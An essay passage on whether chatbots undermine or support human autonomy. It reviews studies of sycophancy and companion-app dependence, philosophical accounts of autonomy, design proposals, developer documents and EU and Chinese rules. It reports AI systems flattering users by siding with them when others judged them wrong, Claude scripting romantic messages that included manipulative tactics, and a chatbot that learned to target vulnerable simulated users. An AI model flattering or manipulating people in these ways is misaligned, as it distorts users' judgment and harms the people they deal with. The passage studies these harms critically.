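Approval matters because developers use people's judgments of replies to train preference models, which score replies by how much people would prefer them, and chatbots then learn to produce replies that score well. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude answer 360 artificial prompts, chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering replies, and let the preference model pick from up to 32 answers to each. It sometimes picked a disempowering reply when a better one was available, but overall its choices neither raised nor lowered the share of such replies by much, whereas selecting for raw approval might raise it. The language model that judged whether replies were disempowering was inconsistent, and sometimes graded identical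 advice differently because one version added something like "but you know best".

Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic when they wrote it. The company has an interest in severe cases being rare, and its models rated the conversations. The other two authors had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they may have been more inclined than most to see disempowerment. Outsiders can't read the conversations, but the researchers published their rating instructions so that others can apply them to other chatbots.

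### Advice that takes the user's side

The Claude study can't show that agreeable replies change anyone, because people who ask for agreement may already have made up their minds. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran experiments to test whether agreeable replies change people. They cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice.

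Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

The researchers then randomly assigned people to replies that took their side or replies that did not.

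| What participants did | Participants | Increase in feeling "in the right" | Decrease in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a reply about an imagined conflict, in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Read a reply about an imagined conflict, supposedly from a person or from an AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat of eight turns | 800 | 25% | 10% |

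The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives. On a seven-point scale, the live chat made them feel about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. Neither the reply's style nor its supposed source made a significant difference, so telling people that advice comes from an AI may not protect them. People also rated the agreeable replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

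In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This may be why people became less willing to apologise, though the researchers did not test this explanation separately.

The experiments measured people's intentions right after a single exchange, not whether they later apologised. Cheng and colleagues also compared agreeable advice with less agreeable advice, rather than with no advice. In the imagined conflicts, the less agreeable reply took the forum's view that the person was in the wrong. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them more stubborn.

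### Three weeks or a year with a companion

Some people use chatbots for company as well as advice. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on their loneliness, social health or relationships. This is some evidence against large effects in either direction, but a trial of this size could miss small ones, and chatting for ten minutes a day because a study requires it is quite different from turning to a chatbot out of loneliness.

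Among people who chatted with Replika, those who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships. The measure counted both helpful and harmful effects, so this doesn't show that lonely people suffered. The study also didn't assign people to see the chatbot as humanlike, so seeing it that way may not have caused the effects.

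Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials from 2025, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues, which also found no lasting benefit to well-being. In Luettgau's trial, people readily followed the AI's personal advice, but doing so did not make them better off.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a longer survey, had more worrying results. It followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and participants had chosen to use the app themselves, so some may have turned to it because their friendships were already failing. The trials avoid this second problem, but Guingrich and Graziano's lasted only weeks, so a slow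 harm to people who choose these companions remains possible.

### A hundred messages in someone else's words

One pattern in the Claude study is harder to judge than the persecution stories. Some users asked Claude what to write in nearly every message to someone they were attracted to, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges in a single conversation. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and the timing, such as "wait 3-4 hours", and sometimes manipulative tactics. The users sent its messages with few or no changes. This description is a language model's summary of many conversations, so we can't tell what any one user cared about.

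Suppose a shy man does this for a month with a woman he has met twice. Friedman would ask whether the man endorses it on reflection. He might well, because he knows what he feels but freezes when he has to write it down, and he would rather court her with help than not at all. By this test, he can be autonomous.

He might withdraw his endorsement later. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Christian is happy to court Roxane with a friend's letters until he learns that she loves the man who wrote them. The Claude users who wrote "it wasn't me" also disowned their messages. But many of those messages had led to quarrels or rejection, and people disown failures more readily than successes. To learn whether the words were theirs, researchers would also have to ask people whose messages had worked.

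Westlund would ask whether the man is ready to answer for what he does. Suppose the woman asks what he meant when he wrote that she reminds him of home. He can tell her if he has made the line his own, but if he has to paste her question into the chatbot, his reasons are the chatbot's, much as the Deferential Wife's were her husband's. Westlund's test concerns the commitments people act on, not how they word a message, so the man could fail to explain the line and still pass by explaining why he wants to see her. If he can't explain that either, he fails, even if he is content to let the chatbot decide.

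On Oshana's account, the man's autonomy depends on how much control he has over his life. He can close the app, and the company that runs it can't evict him or stop him from meeting the woman. He may therefore be as autonomous as before, even if he can't explain a single message. He would be less autonomous if he could no longer get through a day without the chatbot, because the company could then change the chatbot's behaviour or price and he would have to accept the change.

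Another woman might write every message herself, stand by it and defend it well, while her husband reads her phone and can throw her out of the house. She lacks the control that the shy man has, even though she passes the tests of endorsement and answerability, which he may fail.

None of these tests covers the woman who receives his messages. She is deciding whether she likes him based on words and pauses he didn't choose. If the scripts use manipulative tactics, she may have a stronger complaint than he does.

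### Whose values count as authentic?

Sharma and colleagues would ask whether the man's messages express his values. By values they mean lasting principles that guide a person across situations, not passing preferences, and they think people have to discover their own. An AI risks disempowering users when it replaces their judgment with its own, even if its intentions are good. Values in this sense are close to what Friedman says a person cares about most deeply, and discovering them is close to the skill Meyers calls self-discovery.

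The study's definition is stricter than Friedman's in that it also requires true beliefs. If Claude has wrongly convinced the man that the woman is secretly in love with him, he counts as disempowered even if his messages express exactly what he cares about.

Sharma and colleagues set a much less strict standard than Oshana. They hold that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation, so the woman with the controlling husband could count as fully empowered. This is a sensible limit for a study based on transcripts, but it means low rates of situational disempowerment are not evidence that people have much power over their lives.

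The definition also takes people's values as they are. If the Deferential Wife asks for help with a message agreeing to move for her husband's job, a draft that expresses her deference fits her values, while a reply that questions it might count as distorting them. Khader would want to know how the move would affect her life, and Enoch would want to know whether an injustice had taught her to defer, but neither matters under the study's definition.

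In practice, the raters couldn't see the man's values and had to go by how much he delegated. Even if he was writing in his second language and checking that each message meant what he intended, he could get the same rating as someone who no longer knows what they want to say.

### Deference, dependence and loss of skill

Deference means letting someone else's judgment settle a question. Dependence means being unable to manage without someone or something, and loss of skill means getting worse at something for lack of practice. A tourist may defer to a mountain guide for a day without depending on him afterwards, and a novelist may depend on a spelling checker but still decide everything important in her book.

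About 1 in 2,500 conversations in the Claude study showed severe dependence. Some users asked whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching the message limit. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They define overreliance as emotional reliance on a chatbot that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or reduces a person's autonomy. They found such behaviour in 63 per cent of the conversations, but in fewer than 10 per cent of the users' messages. Only 10.5 per cent of the conversations contained visible signs of harm. The donors were volunteers, so these figures may not hold for other users. Researchers should still count dependence and harm separately, because many of the conversations showed overreliance without visible harm.

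*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an observational study of skill loss among doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After several months of routine work with AI assistance, the doctors found fewer growths when they worked without it. The paper also cites studies of satellite navigation and essay writing, but acknowledges that the overall evidence is inconclusive. It adds that people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. Patients could still be harmed while a doctor relearns.

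Losing a skill doesn't always matter for autonomy. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. In their view, the loss is disempowering only if she needs the skill to see the world accurately, sense what matters to her or act on it. Working out what one feels about another person is plausibly such a skill, so if the shy man stops practising it, he could lose some autonomy as well as the ability to write a charming message.

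Margondai and colleagues' theory also predicts "preference inversion", in which people come to experience their dependence as a preference, but this is not an empirical finding. If this happened to the man, he would sincerely endorse his reliance on the chatbot, and Frankfurt would have no objection, much as with the willing addict. Colburn would ask whether the man would still prefer the chatbot's words if he knew that he preferred them because he had forgotten how to find his own.

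### When relying on advice is autonomous

People can govern their lives partly by taking advice. Nobody has time to become a doctor, a lawyer and an electrician, and someone who checked everything herself would have little time for her own plans. A patient who takes a drug without understanding how it works is still pursuing his own aim of getting well. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference is not disempowering in itself, and note that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority.

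A chatbot can serve this purpose too. Suppose a divorced woman knows she writes cruel things when she is angry. On a calm day, she decides to show a chatbot every message she writes to her ex-husband and send only what it approves. She hands over hundreds of small decisions to keep to a larger one of her own. She endorses the arrangement, can explain it to anyone who asks and can end it at any time, so Friedman, Westlund and Oshana could all accept it. Opus 4.5 might still rate her conversations as severe.

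The divorced woman's reliance on the chatbot is reasonable partly because she can see whether she and her former husband quarrel less. Advice about who was in the right is harder to check. People in Cheng's experiments trusted the chatbot more when it took their side, and those who thought their adviser was objective were swayed more. A patient doesn't have to rely only on his own impression of his doctor, because doctors train in medical ethics and their profession expects them to respect his wishes. The divorced woman could ask a friend who knows them both, or ask the chatbot to make the best case for her former husband's side before discussing hers.

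## Can AI systems support autonomy, and who should set the rules?

A divorced woman who asks a chatbot to argue her former husband's side is using it to question her own judgment. *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy* (Kempt, Colombo and Nagel, 2024) argues that machines could support autonomy in this way more generally. The argument starts from relational theory. If other people help a person govern herself by offering new perspectives and making her think, a machine that does the same might help too, especially when the people around her don't.

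### When the people nearby can't help

Their main example is a young pregnant woman in very conservative surroundings. She is inclined to have an abortion because she does not feel emotionally or financially able to raise a child. She can't discuss it with her family or most of her friends because she expects them to reject her. A chatbot could help her work out what she wants, plan her finances and learn about clinics and safety. It would also give her a point of comparison for her family's expectations. The village girl has none if everyone she knows agrees with her aunt.

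Kempt and colleagues use decision theory to distinguish help from interference. In their example, a woman goes without health insurance because she thinks she is unlikely to get sick. If an adviser shows her that the risk is higher than she thought, she may buy a plan even though her values have not changed, much as the village girl chose school after meeting a nurse.

On this view, a machine supports a person's autonomy if it helps them judge how likely each outcome is and how much they value it, but not if it removes options or uses incentives to change the payoffs. This distinction works well for probabilities but less well for values, because people often find out how much they value something while talking about it. A chatbot might ask an accountant to imagine herself at sixty, still doing other people's tax returns. That could help her notice how much she already dislikes her job or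 cause her to dislike it.

### Can a machine recognise anyone?

Some relational accounts of autonomy require more than good advice. Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth argued in 2005 that self-trust, self-respect and self-esteem depend on recognition from other people. Kempt and colleagues accept that a machine can't provide this. A chatbot responds to a user by matching her words with patterns in its training data, without judging her character. It has no interests, and nobody can blame it for its mistakes. Kempt and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't automate their relationships, though machines can help them maintain and extend the ones they have.

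How serious this limit is depends on what a person needs recognition for. Anna came to distrust her own grief after a miscarriage because other people did not treat it as grief. If a chatbot tells her, correctly, that many women grieve after an early miscarriage, she may start to trust her feelings again. On Govier's causal account, that could make her more autonomous even though no person has recognised her. But people have some powers only if others respond in the right way. If builders won't stop work until a woman's husband confirms her refusal, they won't stop because a chatbot accepted it. So the objection shows that a machine cannot replace recognition, but a machine could still help people demand it, for example by helping the woman write to the builders' employer.

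Someone's approval also means little if they would have approved of anything. A friend's support for a decision is reassuring partly because she would have objected to a bad one. The language models that Cheng and colleagues tested often supported people whom others had judged to be in the wrong, so the models' approval is much less reassuring. The pregnant woman needs help thinking, which a chatbot that agrees with whatever she seems to be leaning towards would not give her.

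### One conversation about changing careers

Suppose a 38-year-old accountant tells a chatbot that she is sick of her job and wants to retrain as a nurse. An agreeable chatbot might call this a brave decision and offer to write her resignation letter. Researchers have proposed several better ways for a chatbot to respond.

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) want to protect people's competence and their control over their values within a particular field. They point out that people can seldom tell when an AI system is failing. Radiologists know that a scan will be inaccurate if the patient doesn't hold her breath, and warning lights alert pilots to faults. But a chatbot may state a wrong salary as fluently as a right one. Buijsman and colleagues therefore want systems to warn users when there is reason for doubt, such as when a case is unlike those in the training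 data. The chatbot might tell the accountant that it has little information about people who start nursing at forty.

They would also give the person and the machine separate tasks, because people who mainly check a machine's work tend to check it badly. In one study they cite, consultants solved problems 23 per cent less well when a language model wrote the first draft. In a breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI system examined the scans independently, and patients went for more tests if either one raised a concern. This took less work than the usual two radiologists and detected cancer better. The accountant could write down her own reasons for leaving before the chatbot suggests any. The chatbot could then work out the cost of the course while she talks to some nurses.

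Influence on values is harder to notice. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people who classified medical images with help from a biased AI system kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away. A mistake about an image isn't a value, so this is only indirect evidence that people pick up values in the same way. If they do, they may not notice. Only 30 per cent of people detected the slant in Jakesch and colleagues' writing assistant when it went against their existing opinion, and only 10 per cent did when it agreed with them.

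One remedy is "positive friction", deliberately slowing the user down so that she reflects. Before drafting a resignation letter, the chatbot could ask the accountant what she would miss about her work. Buijsman and colleagues also want systems to adapt to each user's values, because they think today's systems mostly reflect Western ones. This would help an accountant who puts her parents' wishes first and does not want to be told to follow her dreams. But a chatbot that adapts to her completely will never prompt her to ask whether her parents should have so much say.

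### Five limits on changing a person

Kanwal and Tran call their approach Constructive Alignment. They accept that AI systems will change what people want, and propose five limits on how.

| Limit | What it means | What the chatbot might do for the accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Don't set her immediate wants, goals, identity and values against one another | Ask whether three years on a low income fits her commitment to supporting her children |
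| Reflective endorsement | She should still approve of what happened when she looks back | Ask her a year later, as well as at the end of the chat |
| Bounded influence | Don't change her preferences too much or too fast | Avoid talking her from mild boredom into resigning in one evening |
| Epistemic integrity | Don't make her factual beliefs less accurate | Avoid giving her a false idea of nurses' hours, and correct one she already has |
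| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep her options open when it is unclear what she wants | Suggest volunteering at a hospital before she resigns |

Kanwal and Tran give a formula for bounded influence. Let Δ_t be the distance, at step t, between the preferences a person is expected to have with the system and those she would have under a baseline, such as no system. The system must keep each Δ_t below a limit δ and their sum below a budget B.

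Suppose the accountant's wish to be a nurse would stay at 4 out of 10 without the chatbot. With the chatbot, her wish rises to 5, 6, 7 and 7 over four weekly conversations. The distances from the baseline of 4 are 1, 2, 3 and 3, which add up to 9. If δ is 3 and B is 8, the chatbot stays within the first limit but breaks the second in the fourth week. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but it limits how far her wish is from the baseline. A chatbot that raised her wish from 4 to 7 in the first conversation would also stay within δ. To limit speed, they would have to compare each Δ_t with the one before.

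The choice of baseline matters even more. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor could be the baseline for education. If a good careers adviser would have raised the accountant's wish to the same level each week, every distance is zero and the chatbot uses none of its budget. They admit that no intervention is a poor baseline when a person's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. In the village, for example, a tight limit with that baseline would protect whatever the girl's aunt had taught her.

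The limits can also conflict. Kanwal and Tran cite their earlier finding that students' preferences about education changed when someone corrected their mistaken beliefs. Correcting the accountant's idea of nursing might therefore change what she wants by more than the budget allows. Reflective endorsement has a different weakness, because it relies on the preferences she has at the end. A chatbot that talked her into loving nursing would pass this test, just as a feed does if designers judge it by the tastes it created. The other limits are supposed to prevent this, but Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure most of them and where to set them. Their proposal is a theoretical sketch, and they report no trial of it.

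### Helping people towards their own aims

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers have focused on preventing harm and should also help people flourish. It compares an AI system to a doctor or lawyer, who offers knowledge and judgment but leaves the final decision to the client. It also distinguishes "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help her follow her own higher-order goals, from a developer setting those goals for her.

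The accountant might tell the chatbot in January not to let her make big decisions when she is exhausted. If she wants to resign in March, and the chatbot has kept a long-term record of their conversations, it could point out that she also wanted to resign last March, at the end of the tax season. Laukkonen and colleagues would judge such a system partly by whether people learn to do things with less help, so a good result would be that she recognises the pattern herself next year.

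This resembles the divorced woman's arrangement with her chatbot, but it raises the same problem as Alice's burger. If the accountant says in March that this time she means it, the chatbot must decide whether to follow the January instruction or the new one. Letting her cancel the arrangement after a day's delay would be a reasonable compromise, because it would protect her from acting on a passing mood without binding her to an old plan.

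### Do prompts to reflect work?

Researchers have tested designs meant to make people think harder about an AI system's advice, with mixed results. According to Buijsman and colleagues, popular methods of explaining a system's outputs have not helped people reject wrong outputs or predict what the system will do next.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested stronger measures with 199 people. Some had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, for instance, and others had to wait for it. People using these designs were less likely to follow bad advice than people who were given explanations. But people rated the most effective designs worst, so a company that trains its chatbot on users' approval would probably remove such features. The benefit was also greater for people who already enjoyed thinking hard, so those who most needed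 the features might gain least.

Buijsman and colleagues also cite a study by Darvishi and co-authors in which students reviewed one another's work with prompts from an AI tool. When the researchers removed the tool, the students wrote shorter and more generic comments. Self-monitoring checklists, which ask students to check their own comments, partly made up for the loss of the tool, but students who had both did no better than those with the tool alone.

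These experiments measured the quality of decisions or comments, not whether people's choices reflected their values. A prompt that fails to improve a student's review might still help the accountant notice that she is angry with her manager rather than tired of accounting. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people who are considering a new career to a chatbot that asks such questions or one that does not, then asking them a year later whether they stand by their decision.

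### Who decides which changes are good?

Kanwal and Tran admit that a model of changing preferences can't determine which changes are improvements. Somebody has to choose the baseline and set the limits. Whoever does this, whether the company or government officials, decides how far a chatbot may change the accountant's mind.

Laukkonen and colleagues would leave most of these decisions to users and communities. They note that philosophers have disagreed about the good life for over 2,500 years, and they do not expect developers to settle the question. They want "polycentric" governance, in which many legitimate bodies oversee AI systems. They also want basic models that different communities can adapt to their own values. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, would still build the basic models.

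This is a good answer to the worry that one company will impose its values on everybody, but a person can want something different from their community. If the village adapts the chatbot to its customs, the chatbot may repeat the aunt's opinions to the girl, and the pregnant woman would lose what made it useful to her. A community's settings should therefore be a default that each person can change in private, at least for decisions about their own life.

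Individual control has a problem too, because the Deferential Wife might choose a chatbot that helps her defer. Friedman would ask whether she had reflected on this choice, and Khader would ask how it affected her life. Overriding her settings would be paternalistic, but a chatbot can respect them and still mention, when relevant, that other couples take turns choosing where they live. This influence would be modest, and she could check the information or ignore it.

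### What the developers promise

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its chatbot, Claude, to behave and has a direct role in training it. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user asks for something Claude thinks is unwise, it can voice its concerns but should generally respect her wishes. Claude should also consider her long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic.

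Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled to. It accepts the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as asking Claude for code when they don't want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

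This test of reliance resembles the procedural accounts of autonomy and shares some of their problems. On reflection, Benson's student might endorse asking a chatbot every morning whether she looks right. Claude also has to guess what a person would endorse, often from a single conversation. Sharma and colleagues' study of conversations from December 2025, before this constitution appeared, suggests such guesses can go wrong, since users often approved of replies they might later regret.

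OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that ChatGPT's responses should serve the user, not revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". When OpenAI revised the Spec in February 2025, it also stressed intellectual freedom, meaning that AI should help people explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions. In October 2025, OpenAI revised the Spec again to discourage responses that promote isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot. Techyes' *OpenAI outlines how it wants ChatGPT to talk to teens* reports that, with teenagers, the chatbot should put safety first, even when other goals conflict, and encourage offline relationships.

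Both companies therefore say they reject engagement for its own sake and try to balance a user's freedom against her welfare. Anthropic gives a more explicit test for acceptable dependence, while OpenAI's test for engagement depends on what counts as a benefit. Both also give their own instructions priority over those of businesses that build products on the chatbot, and usually give those businesses priority over users. Anthropic says users have some entitlements that businesses can't override, but a college that builds its careers adviser on Claude could still tell it to discuss only the college's own courses.

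Neither company can guarantee that its chatbot will behave as described, as Anthropic admits. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from inside OpenAI, explains that a model's behaviour comes partly from deliberate choices and partly from how those choices generalise, sometimes in ways nobody intended. The companies also have commercial reasons to publish such documents. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has worked hard to present Claude as the safer choice for businesses, partly by pointing to its constitutional approach.

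Critics have asked who holds the companies to their promises. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, welcomes the constitution's publication but asks how loyalty to Anthropic might affect Claude's answers when users compare it with competitors. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, recommend that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law, so that outsiders could judge the company by a standard it did not write. But human rights law offers little guidance on how much a lonely person should depend on a chatbot, so Anthropic would still have to decide many cases itself.

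### What EU law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some forms of influence. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers both supplying and using an AI system, but it applies only when a case meets every element in the table. The table compares two cases: a college whose chatbot falsely tells the accountant that enrolment closes tonight, and the news feed that slowly gave a reader a taste for sensational stories.

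| Element | The false deadline | The news feed |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Yes, deception | Doubtful if the stories are accurate |
| The aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour | Yes | Possibly |
| Appreciable damage to the ability to make an informed decision | Yes, she has no time to check | Hard to show on any one day |
| A decision the person would not otherwise have made | Yes, if she would have waited | Hard to show without knowing what she would have read instead |
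| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Perhaps, if she resigns and borrows 20,000; no, if she loses a small deposit | Usually not |

Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This ban doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. It could protect someone in extreme poverty from a predatory lender's chatbot. Loneliness and heartbreak are not on the list, although they may make people at least as easy to influence as the listed vulnerabilities do.

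The law does not require a company to intend the distortion, since an effect is enough. It is less clear whether the company must intend the technique, because the law uses the word "purposefully". The European Commission said in its 2025 guidelines that a system can use manipulative techniques even if nobody meant it to, for instance because it learned them from human feedback. That would cover a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means.

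### Fairness and dependence

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services pose to society, and to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. These rules suit gradual influence better than Article 5 does, because nobody has to prove that a particular person made a bad decision. But people have to choose the alternative feed, and many will stay with the default.

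The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address addictive design, misleading interfaces and unfair personalisation, with a proposal scheduled for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the plan does not yet protect anyone. It could cover designs that keep people using an app without deceiving them, which Article 5 mostly does not restrict.

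China introduced rules specifically for human-like AI services in 2026. A draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It would bar companies from designing these services to make users dependent or replace human contact. Companies would also have to watch for signs of dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. The final rules may differ from the draft, so these details are a better guide to the regulator's general approach than to companies' exact duties.

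This approach targets dependence itself, even when it involves no deception or bad decision. But to detect dependence, a company has to watch its users' emotions closely, and it could use the same information to influence them. A government that bars companies from shaping people's minds may also still do so itself. China's new politics textbooks, for example, were meant to change students' views. Rules for human-like services would also not cover a writing assistant with no personality that slants people's opinions through its suggestions.

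### Should the law cover gradual influence?

Influence is hardest to regulate when it is slow, honest and unintended. A feed may change someone's tastes over years without telling her anything false, and a chatbot may gradually lower her confidence in her own judgment by being right most of the time. She has no single decision to complain about and can't accuse anyone of trying to harm her.

One argument for regulating this influence is that users can't do much about it themselves. A user can't see how she would have turned out with a different feed. Companies could detect the influence by comparing groups of users, but they have little reason to, and a law that punished only influence they knew about would discourage them from measuring it. Benn and Lazar's structural criticism also applies, because a company can change a whole country's habits by an amount no individual would notice.

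Critics can reply that schools, novels and friends also change people gradually, and no law could forbid that. A regulator would need to know what people would have wanted without the system and decide which changes were bad. Officials who make that decision may protect existing customs or promote their own values, as Hayek might have warned. The measured effects of feeds on attitudes have also been small. A strict law could remove services people value in order to prevent changes they might welcome.

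These objections count strongly against a law that bans changing what people want, but less against a duty to measure such changes. Large platforms could randomly assign consenting users to a feed with or without personalisation for a year or more. Independent researchers could then compare what the two groups read, buy and believe, including away from the platform. Companies could also report how often users try and fail to cut down on using their chatbots. Kanwal and Tran suggest that requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a small company's recipe app would not need such a trial.

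Measurement would require sensitive data, and people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. A trial would also show average effects, which could hide serious harm to a few people, like the simulated users whom Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to single out. Regulators would therefore need to look separately at groups such as teenagers and very heavy users. If a trial found that the personalised feed made teenagers read fewer books, parents, legislators and the teenagers themselves could debate whether that matters.
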